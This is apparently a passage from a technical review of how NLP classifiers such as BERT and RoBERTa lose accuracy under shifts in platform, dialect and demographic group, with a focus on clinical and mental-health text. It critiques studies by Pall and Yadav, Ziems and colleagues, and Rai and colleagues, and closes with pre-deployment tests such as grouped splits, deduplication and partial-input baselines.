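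The scores for models trained and tested on progress notes are probably too high. If the researchers split the 100 notes at random, nearly every case had some versions in the training set and others in the test set, so the models had already been trained on most of the diseases. The paper mentions no step to keep the versions of a case together. This overlap would inflate both the 24.2-point drop and the 19.9-point gap.

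The 13.9-point drop from case reports to progress notes is the most trustworthy of these figures. GPT-4o, which was not trained on either collection, scored 49.5 on the case reports and 47.7 on the progress notes when given only instructions. The progress notes were therefore only slightly harder in themselves, and most of BERT's loss came from the mismatch with its training text.

Most of BERT's errors were false positives. On the progress notes, its recall was 70.7, slightly above LLaMA's 68.9, but its precision was 51.8 against LLaMA's 70.8. Nearly half the spans it marked were wrong. They included "platelets" and "tumour markers", which are not diseases, and the fragment "Hb8" from a haemoglobin result. BERT also cut disease names short.

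Ten doctors wrote up the same ten cases. For both models, scores varied more between cases than between doctors, so individual style mattered less than which diseases the text was about, although BERT did very badly on a few doctors' notes. LLaMA consistently did better than BERT, but the experiment did not separate the effects of LLaMA's size, its broader pretraining and its way of producing the answer. The study also did not test encoders with medical pretraining.

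### From a pooled corpus to Reddit and Twitter

The largest reported losses come from social media. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) fine-tuned four encoders on 35,556 posts from a dataset shared on Kaggle, each labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. They tested the models on 7,620 other posts from the same dataset, 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets.

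Two of the four models were plain BERT and RoBERTa. The other two, Emotion-DistilRoBERTa and GoEmotions-RoBERTa, had already been trained to recognise emotions. GoEmotions-RoBERTa was trained on GoEmotions, the collection that also supplied the Reddit test comments, so its Reddit scores are not an independent test. The scores below are averages over five training runs. AUC is averaged over the four labels, each scored against the rest.

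| Model | AUC, Kaggle | AUC, Reddit | AUC, Twitter | Calibration error, Kaggle | Calibration error, Reddit | Calibration error, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.984 | 0.645 | 0.596 | 0.060 | 0.229 | 0.506 |
| RoBERTa | 0.987 | 0.637 | 0.603 | 0.056 | 0.221 | 0.514 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.983 | 0.685 | 0.611 | 0.058 | 0.208 | 0.542 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | 0.985 | 0.703 | 0.605 | 0.059 | 0.196 | 0.499 |

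Macro F1 fell from between 0.86 and 0.88 to about 0.3 on both platforms. On Reddit, the four encoders were 75% to 79% accurate, but a model that always answers "normal" would have been about 81% accurate. That figure follows from the macro F1 of 0.224 that Pall and Yadav report for such a model. On Twitter, where 44% of tweets count as normal, the encoders were 41% to 47% accurate.

For comments labelled depression, BERT and RoBERTa's recall was 83 percentage points lower on Reddit than on Kaggle, so they found at most 17% of the Reddit ones. On Twitter, the AUC for stress was between 0.52 and 0.54, barely above chance.

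The audit also measures fairness between the two platforms, treating each as a group. RoBERTa predicted depression for Reddit comments at about an eighth of its Kaggle rate, which Pall and Yadav class as a severe disparity. Even a perfect classifier would show a ratio of about one to nine, because depression is the true label for 56.6% of the Kaggle posts and only 6.6% of the Reddit comments. After adjusting for this difference, they found a smaller but still large disparity. The recall figures are clearer, since recall is calculated only on posts and comments whose true label is depression.

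Pall and Yadav then listed the ten words that most influenced each model's output for each label on each platform. They measured influence by how strongly the output responded to small changes in a word's vector, using 200 texts from each platform. With four models and four labels, there were 16 pairs of lists to compare between any two platforms. The Kaggle and Twitter lists had no word in common in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and the Kaggle and Reddit lists had none in common in eight. No pair of lists, on any two platforms, shared more than three words.

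The small overlap between the top-ten word lists is weak evidence that the models processed the new texts differently. A word can't reach the Twitter top ten unless it occurs in the 200 sampled tweets, which are short. Lists from two separate samples of Kaggle posts would be a useful baseline, since they might also overlap little, but the audit compares its results only with random draws from the whole vocabulary. The lists also come from one training run per model, and Pall and Yadav themselves warn that this way of scoring words can be unstable.

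### What temperature scaling repaired

RoBERTa's accuracy on the tweets was 46%, with a calibration error of 0.514. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97%. This resembles the two-cue example, where accuracy halved but confidence barely changed.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction for misplaced confidence. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it gives each label k a score z_k. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, T, before converting the scores to probabilities:

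p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T)

T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a larger T brings them closer together, and a smaller T spreads them apart. A developer chooses T using labelled texts from the new setting, picking the value that makes their correct labels most probable overall. Pall and Yadav chose T on a tenth of each test set (625 comments and 286 tweets) and measured the result on the rest.

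The best values of the temperature T ranged from 3.14 to 9.52, and the average calibration error over the eight pairings of model and platform fell from 0.364 to 0.044. The correction lowers the models' confidence in their predictions. For example, if a model gives one of the four labels 99% and splits the remainder evenly, T = 9.52, the value for RoBERTa on Twitter, reduces that 99% to 38%, compared with 25% for a random guess.

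In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) combined three encoders trained on Reddit posts. The best calibration temperature (T) for the combination was 0.886 on posts from the same corpus, so the system was slightly too cautious there. On a second Reddit corpus by other authors, the best T was above 1. A developer who had calibrated only on the first corpus would have sharpened the probabilities on the second, where they needed softening.

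Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number, which never changes which label has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same (*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017, the original paper on the method). *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves that no other linear rescaling has this property. With two labels, temperature scaling also leaves AUC unchanged because it preserves the ranking of predictions, but with more labels AUC can change, contrary to what Pall and Yadav state.

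A label's AUC depends on how texts rank by that label's probability, which also depends on the scores of all the other labels. An example with two texts can use a temperature of 4, which is close to the audit's values for Reddit.

| | Depression | Normal | Anxiety | Stress | Depression at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Text B | 38% | 60% | 1% | 1% | 34% |

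Text A ranks above text B for depression before scaling and below it afterwards. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar example in which the order of the models' most confident predictions changes. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) derives the condition for such a swap and argues that swaps are rare. In the audit's own results, AUC changed by between −0.010 and +0.033. The error makes little difference to the practical conclusion, because a gain of 0.033 is small beside a loss of 0.37. Temperature scaling corrected the models' confidence but left them nearly as bad at telling the labels apart.

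### What a few hundred new labels added

Pall and Yadav also fine-tuned each model for three more passes on the same 625 comments and 286 tweets, then tested the fine-tuned models on the remaining 90% of each set.

| Model | Reddit AUC before | Reddit AUC after | Twitter AUC before | Twitter AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.598 | 0.770 |
| RoBERTa | 0.634 | 0.862 | 0.606 | 0.805 |
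| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.681 | 0.846 | 0.611 | 0.961 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | 0.701 | 0.925 | 0.608 | 0.822 |

The average gain from retraining was 0.216, or 0.197 without the exceptional result for Emotion-DistilRoBERTa on Twitter. Each gain comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but all eight are at least 0.166. Retraining also brought calibration error below 0.10 in every case, though temperature scaling achieved a lower error in seven of the eight. If a developer already has a few hundred labelled texts from the new setting and wants the model to tell the labels apart, training on those texts is clearly better than using them for temperature scaling.

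The gain does not show how much of the original loss came from the change of platform. From the new examples, the models learned both how people write on Reddit and Twitter and what the labels mean in the test sets, which differs from what they mean in the original training data.

### Did the change of platform cause the loss?

Pall and Yadav conclude that it did, and that their choice of labels did not. Both halves of that conclusion are doubtful.

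*CPC-CMS* (2025), which also uses the Kaggle corpus, describes it as a compilation that already includes Reddit and Twitter posts. The clearest difference in form is length, with the Kaggle posts averaging 118 words, the Reddit comments 13.5 and the tweets 19. Pall and Yadav cut every text at 64 tokens, which shortened about 59% of the Kaggle test posts, almost no tweets and no Reddit comments. The models therefore learned mainly from the openings of longer accounts. Every model used the same limit, so the audit can't show whether a longer one would have reduced or increased the loss.

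The training labels cover more than the conditions they name. *Efficient or Powerful?* (2025) divides the same corpus into seven classes, and only 29% of the 52,681 statements are labelled depression. The audit's 56.6% for depression fits closely if Pall and Yadav also counted posts labelled suicidal or bipolar, and their share for stress fits if it includes posts labelled personality disorder.

The test labels, by contrast, derive from *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), for which raters judged which emotions the writer of a short Reddit comment was expressing. Pall and Yadav then relabelled sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment as "depression", nervousness and fear as "anxiety", and anger and annoyance as "stress". (Their scheme also lists "anxiety" and "frustration" as source emotions, but GoEmotions has no such labels.) Raters marked one example in *GoEmotions*,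 "Guilty of doing this tbph", as remorse, so it counts as "depression" under this scheme.

The tweets have the same problem. Another is that a machine assigned their emotion labels, according to Hugging Face, which hosts the collection. The sample tweet there is by someone who feels sad but expects to snap out of it soon. It is labelled sadness, so it too counts as depressed. A classifier that had learned to recognise people describing a depressive illness should label both texts normal, and both answers would count as errors in the audit.

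Pall and Yadav tested whether the mapping from emotion labels to mental health categories mattered by trying four versions of it, such as a two-way split between normal and everything else. AUC fell by 27% to 39% under every version. But all four start from the same emotion labels, so none tests whether those emotions indicate a mental health condition. The results for the two-way split and for the version that merges anxiety and stress are also identical to the decimal for every model on both platforms, which suggests that one is a copy of the other and that the paper reports results for only three versions.

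The best evidence that the labels matter comes from the models already trained on emotions. GoEmotions-RoBERTa had been trained to recognise emotions in GoEmotions comments, so the register of the Reddit test was familiar. Some of the test comments may even have been in its training data. *Expansion Quantization Network* (2024) gives the size of the official test split as 5,427 comments, fewer than the 6,257 in the audit, so Pall and Yadav must have drawn at least some from elsewhere in the collection. Their 2,883 tweets likewise exceed the 2,000 in the official test split listed by TensorFlow, a software library. Yet after fine-tuning on the Kaggle labels, GoEmotions-RoBERTa reached an AUC of only 0.703 on Reddit, and training on 625 labelled comments then raised this to 0.925. Unfamiliar language can hardly explain this pattern. The Kaggle training had either taught the model a different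 meaning for the labels or overwritten much of what it had learned about emotions. Emotion-DistilRoBERTa's rise from 0.611 to 0.961 after training on 286 tweets suggests the same.

Emotion labels are also hard to predict even when the type of text doesn't change. Demszky and colleagues trained BERT directly on GoEmotions and reached an average F1 of 0.46 over the emotions and the neutral class, with 0.28 for disappointment and zero for grief. This difficulty limits how well any model could do on the Reddit test, but the AUC of 0.925 after retraining shows that the limit is well above the transferred models' scores.

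Classifiers can detect stress in short posts when the labels concern stress. *StressRoBERTa* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.82 on tweets and 0.81 on Reddit posts from a collection about stress, and even plain BERT scored 0.80 and 0.79. These scores suggest that the audit's near-chance result for stress on Twitter was due in large part to the label, which stood for anger. They don't establish that a classifier trained on one platform can work on another without new labels.

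The starting score of 0.98 may be too high as well. Pall and Yadav split their corpus at random and report no check for near-duplicate posts. When Boulila and colleagues checked a random split of their own Reddit corpus, which included artificially altered copies of posts, 29% of the test posts were near-duplicates of training posts. They also cite a study in which macro F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 after the researchers kept all pieces of the same post on the same side of the split. The Kaggle corpus may have much less overlap, but any overlap would exaggerate the drop in score on Reddit and Twitter.

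The audit is good evidence that a classifier with an AUC of 0.98 on its own corpus can be nearly useless for a related task on other text, and that its stated confidence does not reveal the problem. The drop of 0.28 to 0.39 in AUC is not an estimate of the effect of register. Measuring that effect would require holding the content and labels fixed and varying only the wording. Xia (2026) did this for large language models in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, and their diagnostic accuracy varied by less than three points.

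## What does dialect do to these models?

Dialect is easier than most kinds of register to vary in a test while keeping the content fixed, because linguists have described many dialect features as grammatical rules. A program can apply those rules to an existing test set without changing the correct answers. These tests capture only part of the problem, because people who speak a dialect may differ from the people in a training corpus in three ways.

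Dialect speakers may use different grammar and spelling to express the same meaning. "I don't have no pain" and "I don't have any pain" deserve the same label, so a model that labels them differently has failed under covariate shift. Dialect speakers may also use words that were rare in the encoder's pretraining text, or spellings that its tokenizer splits into fragments. They may also describe illness differently, so that a phrase often associated with depression in one group has little to do with it in another. This is concept shift, and it would affect even an encoder that had learned every word of the dialect.

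### Rewriting standard tests in a dialect

African American Vernacular English (AAVE) has nearly 33 million speakers, according to *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote a program to turn seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests, into synthetic AAVE. The program made 11 kinds of grammatical change, such as dropping "are" from "We are better than before", and swapped words using 1,988 pairs learned from tweets, such as "with" and "wit". Three AAVE speakers from Atlanta judged each of 2,556 rewritten sentences. For every rule they assessed, a majority accepted at least 91% of the changes. Speakers also built a smaller test set by approving rewritten sentences or supplying their own translations.

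The table shows RoBERTa's scores on the six tasks for which Ziems and colleagues report results on speaker-checked text. Scores are percentages correct, except for sentence similarity, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Trained on standard English, tested on standard English | Trained on standard English, tested on rewritten text | Trained on standard English, tested on speaker-checked AAVE | Trained on both, tested on speaker-checked AAVE |
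|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 93.2 |
| Whether two questions match | 90.9 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 92.8 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 83.6 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| Sentence similarity | 89.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE, a small set) | 66.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 67.6 |

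On five of the six tasks, the model lost between 1.2 and 2.6 points on the speaker-checked text, far less than the 14 to 24 points that encoders lost when the type of text changed. The smaller losses still matter for a model that is usually right. On film reviews, the error rate rose by about half, from 5.4% to 8.0%. Training on both varieties recovered some of the loss with almost no drop on standard English.

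The average drop also hides how many individual answers changed. Ziems and colleagues took the MNLI pairs that RoBERTa had classified correctly and applied one kind of change at a time to the second sentence. Swapping words made the model misclassify 5.9% of the 4,902 affected pairs, or about 290. That alone would lower its score on the full test of 9,682 pairs by about three points, but it scored only 0.8 points lower on the fully rewritten test. The rewriting must therefore have turned many wrong answers into right ones. A clinic that looked only at the average would miss this instability, which could change the result for individual patients.

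Double negatives are the dialect feature most relevant to health. They caused errors on 43 of 625 pairs, and in 29 of those the model chose "contradiction". It may have treated the second negative in "not see no resemblance" as changing the meaning. If a symptom classifier made the same mistake, it could record pain in a patient who had denied having any. None of the GLUE tasks concerns symptoms, so the size of that risk is unknown.

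Ziems and colleagues point out that the program adds far more dialect features than most people use at once, and speakers vary their use of those features with the situation, so the results probably exaggerate the loss. But the rules can't reproduce everything that distinguishes real AAVE, and the model did slightly worse on the speaker-checked text than on the purely synthetic text in every task.

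### Classifying a message and extracting its details

A system that handles patients' messages may have to work out what the patient wants, such as an appointment, and extract details such as the date. Dialogue researchers call these tasks intent recognition and slot filling. *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties* (Artemova, Blaschke and Plank, 2024) measures how dialect affects both.

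They wrote 18 rules that turn standard German into colloquial German. One replaces "Kafkas Werke" (Kafka's works) with "Kafka seine Werke" (literally "Kafka his works"), and another puts family names before given names. They fine-tuned six multilingual encoders on English requests to virtual assistants and flight-booking systems, then tested them on German requests from four collections. On the unmodified German requests, intent accuracy averaged 76.4% and slot F1 averaged 69.4.

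They also ran the experiment in English with 118 AAVE rules from Multi-VALUE, a successor to VALUE. Those rules draw on an atlas of 235 grammatical features in 75 varieties of English.

| Test text | Rules applied | Loss in intent accuracy (points) | Loss in slot F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquial German | One at a time | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Colloquial German | All 18 | 4.6 | 21.6 |
| AAVE | One at a time | 0.1 | 9.9 |
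| AAVE | All 118 | 2.5 | 49.4 |

The encoders' performance dropped much more on slots than on intents. This makes sense, because a request to cancel an alarm usually still contains the word for "alarm" after the grammar changes. Slot filling requires finding the exact start and end of each detail, and dialect rules often change the order or number of words. When the program turned "Angela Merkel" into "Merkel Angela", the encoders often labeled it as two separate people. They also tended to give a slot label to the extra verb that some colloquial forms add.

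The loss of 49.4 points is not a realistic estimate for AAVE speakers, since nobody uses 118 dialect features at once. Two native speakers also disagreed about the German rules. They rated 200 rewritten sentences for fluency and gave average scores of 3.9 and 4.6 out of 5, but for a rule about verb order, one gave an average of 1 and the other 5. The construction is regional, and only one of the speakers already knew it.

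Fine-tuning on German requests reduced the average slot loss from 21.6 points to 6.3, while the intent loss stayed about the same. Most of the slot loss therefore came from combining the gap between English and German with the gap between standard and colloquial German. A hospital that fine-tunes an encoder in the local standard language should expect a slot loss closer to 6.3 points, if its patients' dialect follows rules like these.

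The results suggest that dialect is a greater risk for extracting details than for classifying whole messages. Other distribution shifts can have the opposite effect. When the epilepsy pipeline moved to Michigan, it extracted seizure dates almost as well as before but lost more on classification. The difference seems to depend on whether the shift changes the words around the detail to be extracted.

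### Whether pretraining included the dialect

Arabic is a useful test of pretraining because most formal writing uses Modern Standard Arabic, while people speak and post online in regional dialects. AraBERT was trained mainly on formal sources such as Wikipedia and news, and MARBERT on a billion tweets in both standard Arabic and dialects.

Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2025), in *MuDRiC*, compared them on telling sentences that make sense from ones that don't, such as "I usually wear a shoe on my head." They had GPT-4o translate each of 33,288 standard Arabic sentences into Egyptian, Gulf, Levantine and Moroccan Arabic. Native speakers checked 50 sentences per dialect and found no errors.

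AraBERT's accuracy fell from 91.5% on the standard sentences to 49.95% on the extended collection, about the 50% expected from guessing. MARBERT was 80.1% accurate on the extended collection. Elozeiri and colleagues suggest that AraBERT's pretraining on standard Arabic left it poorly prepared for dialects.

That explanation can't account for the whole gap. Standard sentences make up a fifth of the extended collection, so a model that kept its 91.5% accuracy on those and guessed on the dialects would score about 58%. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on English, reached 75.3% on standard Arabic after fine-tuning, so it would be strange if an Arabic encoder learned nothing from a much larger training set in related dialects. All three versions of AraBERT that the researchers trained on the extended data scored within 0.2 points of 50%, which looks more like a training failure than a measure of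 how far the dialects differ. MARBERT's result shows that an encoder whose pretraining included dialect can learn the task across dialects, but not how much worse a properly trained AraBERT would do.

MARBERT did about equally well on standard, Egyptian, Gulf and Levantine Arabic, but noticeably worse on Moroccan. The drop remained when the researchers added information about which words occur near each other, or trained the encoder to ignore differences between dialects. They attribute it to Moroccan Arabic being further from standard Arabic and the other dialects. Pretraining on a mix of dialects may therefore be of limited help to speakers of a dialect that differs greatly from the rest.

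A broader comparison in Khalak, Issam and Spanakis (2026), *From FusHa to Folk*, supports this but is more favourable to encoders pretrained on standard Arabic. They froze many Arabic encoders and trained a simple classifier on their vectors to identify sentiment, names and parts of speech. Encoders pretrained on standard Arabic often transferred well to dialects and sometimes beat encoders built for that dialect. The dialect encoders consistently did better only when they had been trained on a lot of dialect text. The amount ranged from 1.9 million tokens for an Algerian encoder to about 2.7 billion for a Saudi one.

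Transfer also tended to be worse for dialects spoken farther from Yemen, which Khalak and colleagues chose as a stand-in for the home of standard Arabic. The weak Moroccan result fits this pattern, since Morocco is at the other end of the Arab world. They acknowledge that the choice of Yemen is disputable, and other research places standard Arabic closest to Palestinian Arabic. They also found signs that dialects can interfere with each other when one encoder is trained on all of them. Developers therefore can't assume that an encoder for all of Arabic is better than one for a single dialect.

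The most health-related of these Arabic tests uses tweets about mental illness. For *MentalMARBERT*, Almalki, Alharigy and colleagues (2026) had four experts sort 50,670 tweets into five disorders and a "none" class. Before fine-tuning, the researchers continued pretraining three encoders on about 250,000 unlabelled tweets about mental health. The table gives the average macro F1 over five rounds, each tested on a different fifth of the labelled tweets.

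| Encoder | Without extra pretraining | With extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| AraBERT (Twitter version) | 0.8524 | 0.8520 |
| CAMeLBERT | 0.8530 | 0.8525 |
| MARBERT | 0.8537 | 0.8617 |

Without the extra pretraining, the three encoders' scores differ by only 0.0013, whereas AraBERT and MARBERT differ by 30 points on the sense-making task. One reason for the smaller gap may be that this AraBERT is the version made for Twitter. Almalki and colleagues attribute its lack of improvement to pretraining on formal text, but that explanation fits the standard version better. The large labelled set probably also helped narrow the differences between the encoders.

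Extra pretraining helped only MARBERT, raising its macro F1 by 0.008. The p-value was 0.03, but the researchers ran 12 such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this gain could well be chance. The gain in accuracy, from 86.8% to 87.8%, is better supported, with a p-value of about 0.001. The scores show that these encoders can sort Arabic mental health tweets that resemble their training data. But they pool tweets from different dialects, so they don't show whether the encoders work as well for Moroccan patients as for Saudi ones.

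### Depression in Facebook posts by Black and White Americans

Dialect rules keep the meaning fixed, so they can't show whether groups express an illness differently. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied that question among American Facebook users who completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, stated their race and shared their status updates.

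Rai and colleagues dropped anyone with fewer than 300 words of posts, then matched Black and White participants on age and gender. This left 868 people, half in each group and 76% female. The typical person had written over 12,000 words, and the two groups wrote similar amounts. The researchers also cite two earlier studies in which the PHQ-9 measured depression the same way across racial groups, so a fault in the questionnaire is unlikely to explain their results.

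They first tested known signs of depression. White participants with higher PHQ-9 scores used more first-person singular words, such as "I" and "my". Black participants used these words more often overall, but those with higher scores did not use them more. Of 23 negative topics associated with depression in the whole sample, five were associated with it only among White participants. These included feeling like an outsider, worthlessness and self-criticism.

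They then trained models to predict each person's PHQ-9 score. One kind used counts of words and phrases, word categories and topics. The other used vectors from the last two layers of a frozen BERT. Both kinds used ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for people held out of training.

| Features | Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
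|---|---|---|---|
| Words, categories and topics | White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Words, categories and topics | Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT vectors | White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT vectors | Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

With BERT vectors, the model trained on White users explained about 12% of the variation in PHQ-9 scores among White users (a correlation of 0.347) and about 1% among Black users (0.104). The paper's p-values imply about 434 people in each test, so the gap between the two correlations is very unlikely to be chance.

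Training on Black users' posts did not close the gap. The resulting model's correlation on other Black users was 0.058, which is indistinguishable from zero. Different wording alone would not explain this, because the model should have learned the words Black users use when depressed. Rai and colleagues suggest in the paper that the features may have missed the relevant signs, or that Black users' Facebook posts may contain few signs of depression. In an interview with Penn Today, the university's news site, Rai added that 434 people may be too few for a model to learn the signs, and that stigma might keep Black users from showing depression on social media.

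The published correlations also can't show whether a model's predictions are too high or too low for a whole group. Black participants used "I" more often whatever their PHQ-9 score, so a model that had learned from White users to treat "I" as a sign of depression could overestimate depression in Black users.

### Two objections to the Facebook study

The journal published two letters about the study in July 2024. One of them, *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024), argues that the results may reflect the setting, since Facebook posts are public and many people hide their feelings there. Black users may have extra reasons to do so because depression can be linked to experiences of racism. The letter argues that therapy sessions and private messages would give people more room to talk about mental health. It also suggests that newer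 models, trained on much more varied text than BERT's books and Wikipedia, might understand Black users' writing better.

The point about public posting is strong, so the results are a poor guide to how well a model would work on conversations with a clinician. The point about BERT is weaker, because the models based on words and topics showed the same gap and beat the BERT models in all four comparisons. Those models learned nothing from Wikipedia or books about how to represent a sentence, so BERT's pretraining can't be the main cause. Unfamiliar vocabulary may still have contributed, for example because varied spellings split one word's counts.

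In the other letter, *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) asks why models trained on Black users did better on White users than on other Black users, even though models usually do best on the group they trained on. Wang sees this as a reason to doubt the results and notes that the paper doesn't give the sizes of the training and test sets.

The simple answer to the puzzle is that a sign of depression can be more strongly correlated with PHQ-9 scores in one group than in the other. Suppose a model uses a single sign whose correlation is 0.35 among White users and 0.10 among Black users. Its predictions will have those same correlations whichever group it trained on, because training affects only how much weight it gives the sign. The puzzling differences are also small. A standard test for the difference between two correlations gives p-values of about 0.13 for the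 BERT vectors (0.161 against 0.058) and 0.24 for the other features (0.204 against 0.126).

Wang's second objection is that Rai and colleagues should have fine-tuned BERT or used a larger model before suggesting that depression may not show in Black users' language. Fine-tuning nearly doubled BERT's F1 on the pathology reports, but here the model would have had few people to learn from. In Danylenko and Unold's experiment, a fine-tuned RoBERTa never beat guessing the average PHQ-8 score. Fine-tuning might also raise the scores for both groups without closing the gap between them. Because Rai and colleagues didn't test this, their study is evidence about frozen BERT vectors, not fine-tuned encoders.

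The study also can't separate race from other factors associated with it. Rai and colleagues write that their matched design rules out other explanations, but they matched only on age and gender. Income, education and region could still differ between the groups, and De Freitas notes that Black Americans themselves vary widely in such respects. The researchers also didn't measure dialect. Some Black participants may write in standard English on Facebook, and others may use AAVE in only some posts.

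In an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, the researchers called for racially diverse training data. Their results suggest that diversity alone would not be enough, because the model trained only on Black users was the worst at predicting their depression. A developer would also have to check the model's results for each group separately.

### Dialect in clinical conversations

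No published study appears to have fine-tuned an encoder on clinical conversations in one dialect and tested it on conversations in another. The nearest evidence is indirect. Rewritten test sets isolate grammar and vocabulary but contain no patients, and the Facebook study has depression scores for its participants but no conversations or fine-tuned encoders. An audit of large language models in Nigerian Pidgin used only 20 cases. If a model got two of 20 wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from 3% to 30%, so a test of that size can reveal a serious problem but can't precisely measure a smaller one.

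When a consultation is spoken, transcription can also introduce errors before the encoder receives any text. Ziems and colleagues cite earlier research that found severe racial disparities in the speech recognition used by virtual assistants. If the transcription software makes more mistakes with one dialect, even an encoder that handled that dialect perfectly would receive worse transcripts. Tests on corrected transcripts would not measure the effect of these mistakes.

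## Which tests reveal the failure before a model is used?

Developers can find many of these failures before a clinic uses a model, and the most useful tests often take the least effort. Several need only the original corpus and a few minutes of computing, while others need a second corpus, hand-written test sentences or clinicians' time. Each test detects a particular kind of failure, so a model can pass several and still fail on a clinic's messages.

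The main worked example here is Verma's audit of a fake-news corpus rather than a clinical one. Verma ran most of the tests that need little compute on the same data, so their results can be compared. The corpus contains 21,417 genuine Reuters articles and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The tests on simple models took about 12 minutes in total on one ordinary processor, and those on DistilBERT took another 32 minutes on a laptop's graphics card.

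### Splits by patient, site and topic

A random split assigns each text to training or test by chance. A grouped split keeps all texts from one patient, site or topic in the same set. Grouping needs no extra annotation if the corpus records where each text came from.

Splitting by patient prevents a model from scoring well by recognising patients. It does not detect reliance on a cue that all the patients share, such as an interviewer's script, because the test patients were interviewed with the same script. Splitting by site can detect reliance on one hospital's habits, but it requires at least two sites, each with both positive and negative cases. Splitting by topic shows whether a classifier depends on subject matter.

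Verma compared a random split, a chronological split and one that held out whole topics. The table shows F1 for detecting fake articles.

| Test articles | Word-counting model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the corpus | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Latest fifth by date | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| Topics absent from training | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| Same topics, fakes made as common as in the random test | 0.943 | 0.689 |
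| Same topics, best possible cut-off | 0.889 | 0.802 |

DistilBERT scored an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics, but 0.259 in the new setting. A developer without labels from the new setting would have had only that kind of validation data, and so no warning of the drop.

On the new topics, DistilBERT caught nearly every fake article but also flagged about 77% of the genuine ones. Only 12% of the test articles were fake, so just 15% of the articles it flagged were fake. Labeling every article fake would give an F1 score of 0.21.

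The last two rows of the table show that a drop in F1 can exaggerate how much worse a model has become. Fakes were much rarer in the new topics than in the random test, and this alone lowers F1. The cut-off was also badly placed, and finding a better one would take labelled articles from the new topics. But DistilBERT did worse than the word-counting model after either adjustment. Its AUC on the new topics was still 0.965, so reporting only AUC would have hidden most of the problem.

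The topic split tests for differences in publication as well as topic, because the topic labels in this corpus also reflect which publication an article came from. The chronological split revealed almost no problems, which Verma attributes to publishers keeping the same house style throughout the period. Similarly, a depression classifier that relied on an interview script would pass a test split by date if the interviewers never changed the script.

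### Duplicates

Duplicate texts can inflate a score even when the classes are balanced and the split is random. In a simple random split of Verma's corpus, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing duplicates before splitting lowered F1 by only 0.7 points, because the remaining articles were still easy to tell apart by style.

*Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* (Sikosana, 2026) applied the same control to two collections of COVID-19 posts and articles. On one, every model except a random forest still scored a macro F1 above 0.994. That collection took its true items from verified publishers and its false items from fact-checking sources, so the models could have learned to tell the sources apart. Removing exact duplicates does not prevent this. It also misses paraphrases and lightly edited copies, like the near-duplicates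 Boulila and colleagues found among their Reddit posts. Finding those requires a similarity search and some manual checking.

### A word-counting model

A linear model on word counts takes seconds to train and provides a baseline for the encoder's score. If the two scores are close, vocabulary alone can separate the classes in that corpus. The developer can then read the words with the largest weights. In Verma's audit, these included "said" and the names of weekdays for genuine articles, and "video" and "getty" (from image credits) for fake ones. In a depression corpus with the same fault, "therapist" might have a high weight.

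Another useful test is to measure how much training data a simple model needs. Verma's linear model reached an F1 of 0.933 with only 543 training articles, which suggests that the cues are plentiful and easy to learn.

On Sikosana's harder collection, a linear model scored 0.957 and a combination of five small neural networks scored 0.927. The linear model had a slight advantage because it also trained on the validation texts, while the networks had no pretraining and made only two passes over the data. Sikosana trained and tested every model within a single collection and did not include BERT-style encoders. The result shows that word counts are a strong baseline for this kind of text, but it does not show that they transfer better.

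A linear model can score well for legitimate reasons, because in some texts, such as surgical notes, single words can be the right evidence. The encoder may still rely on misleading cues when the linear score is low, since it can also use cues that depend on word order.

### Partial inputs

A partial-input test trains a model on information that should not be enough to predict the label. A model trained on only the interviewer's side of depression interviews still scored well. In the fake-news corpus, a model given only each article's topic label, with a vocabulary of nine words, had a perfect F1 of 1.000 because no topic label occurs in both classes.

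A high score on partial input shows that the corpus contains a cue, but not that a model trained on the full text uses it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests AI systems that judge where another AI system went wrong, checks this more directly by moving one cue within an example and changing nothing else. Any change in the answer must then come from the cue. For a depression classifier, a developer could delete the question about therapy from a transcript, leave the patient's words unchanged and see whether the prediction changes.

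A low score on partial input can also mislead. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with pairs of sentences in which the researchers planted one code word per sentence. Each of the nine pairs of code words stood for one of three labels. Any single code word was compatible with more than one label, so a model could not determine the label from one sentence but could do so perfectly from both.

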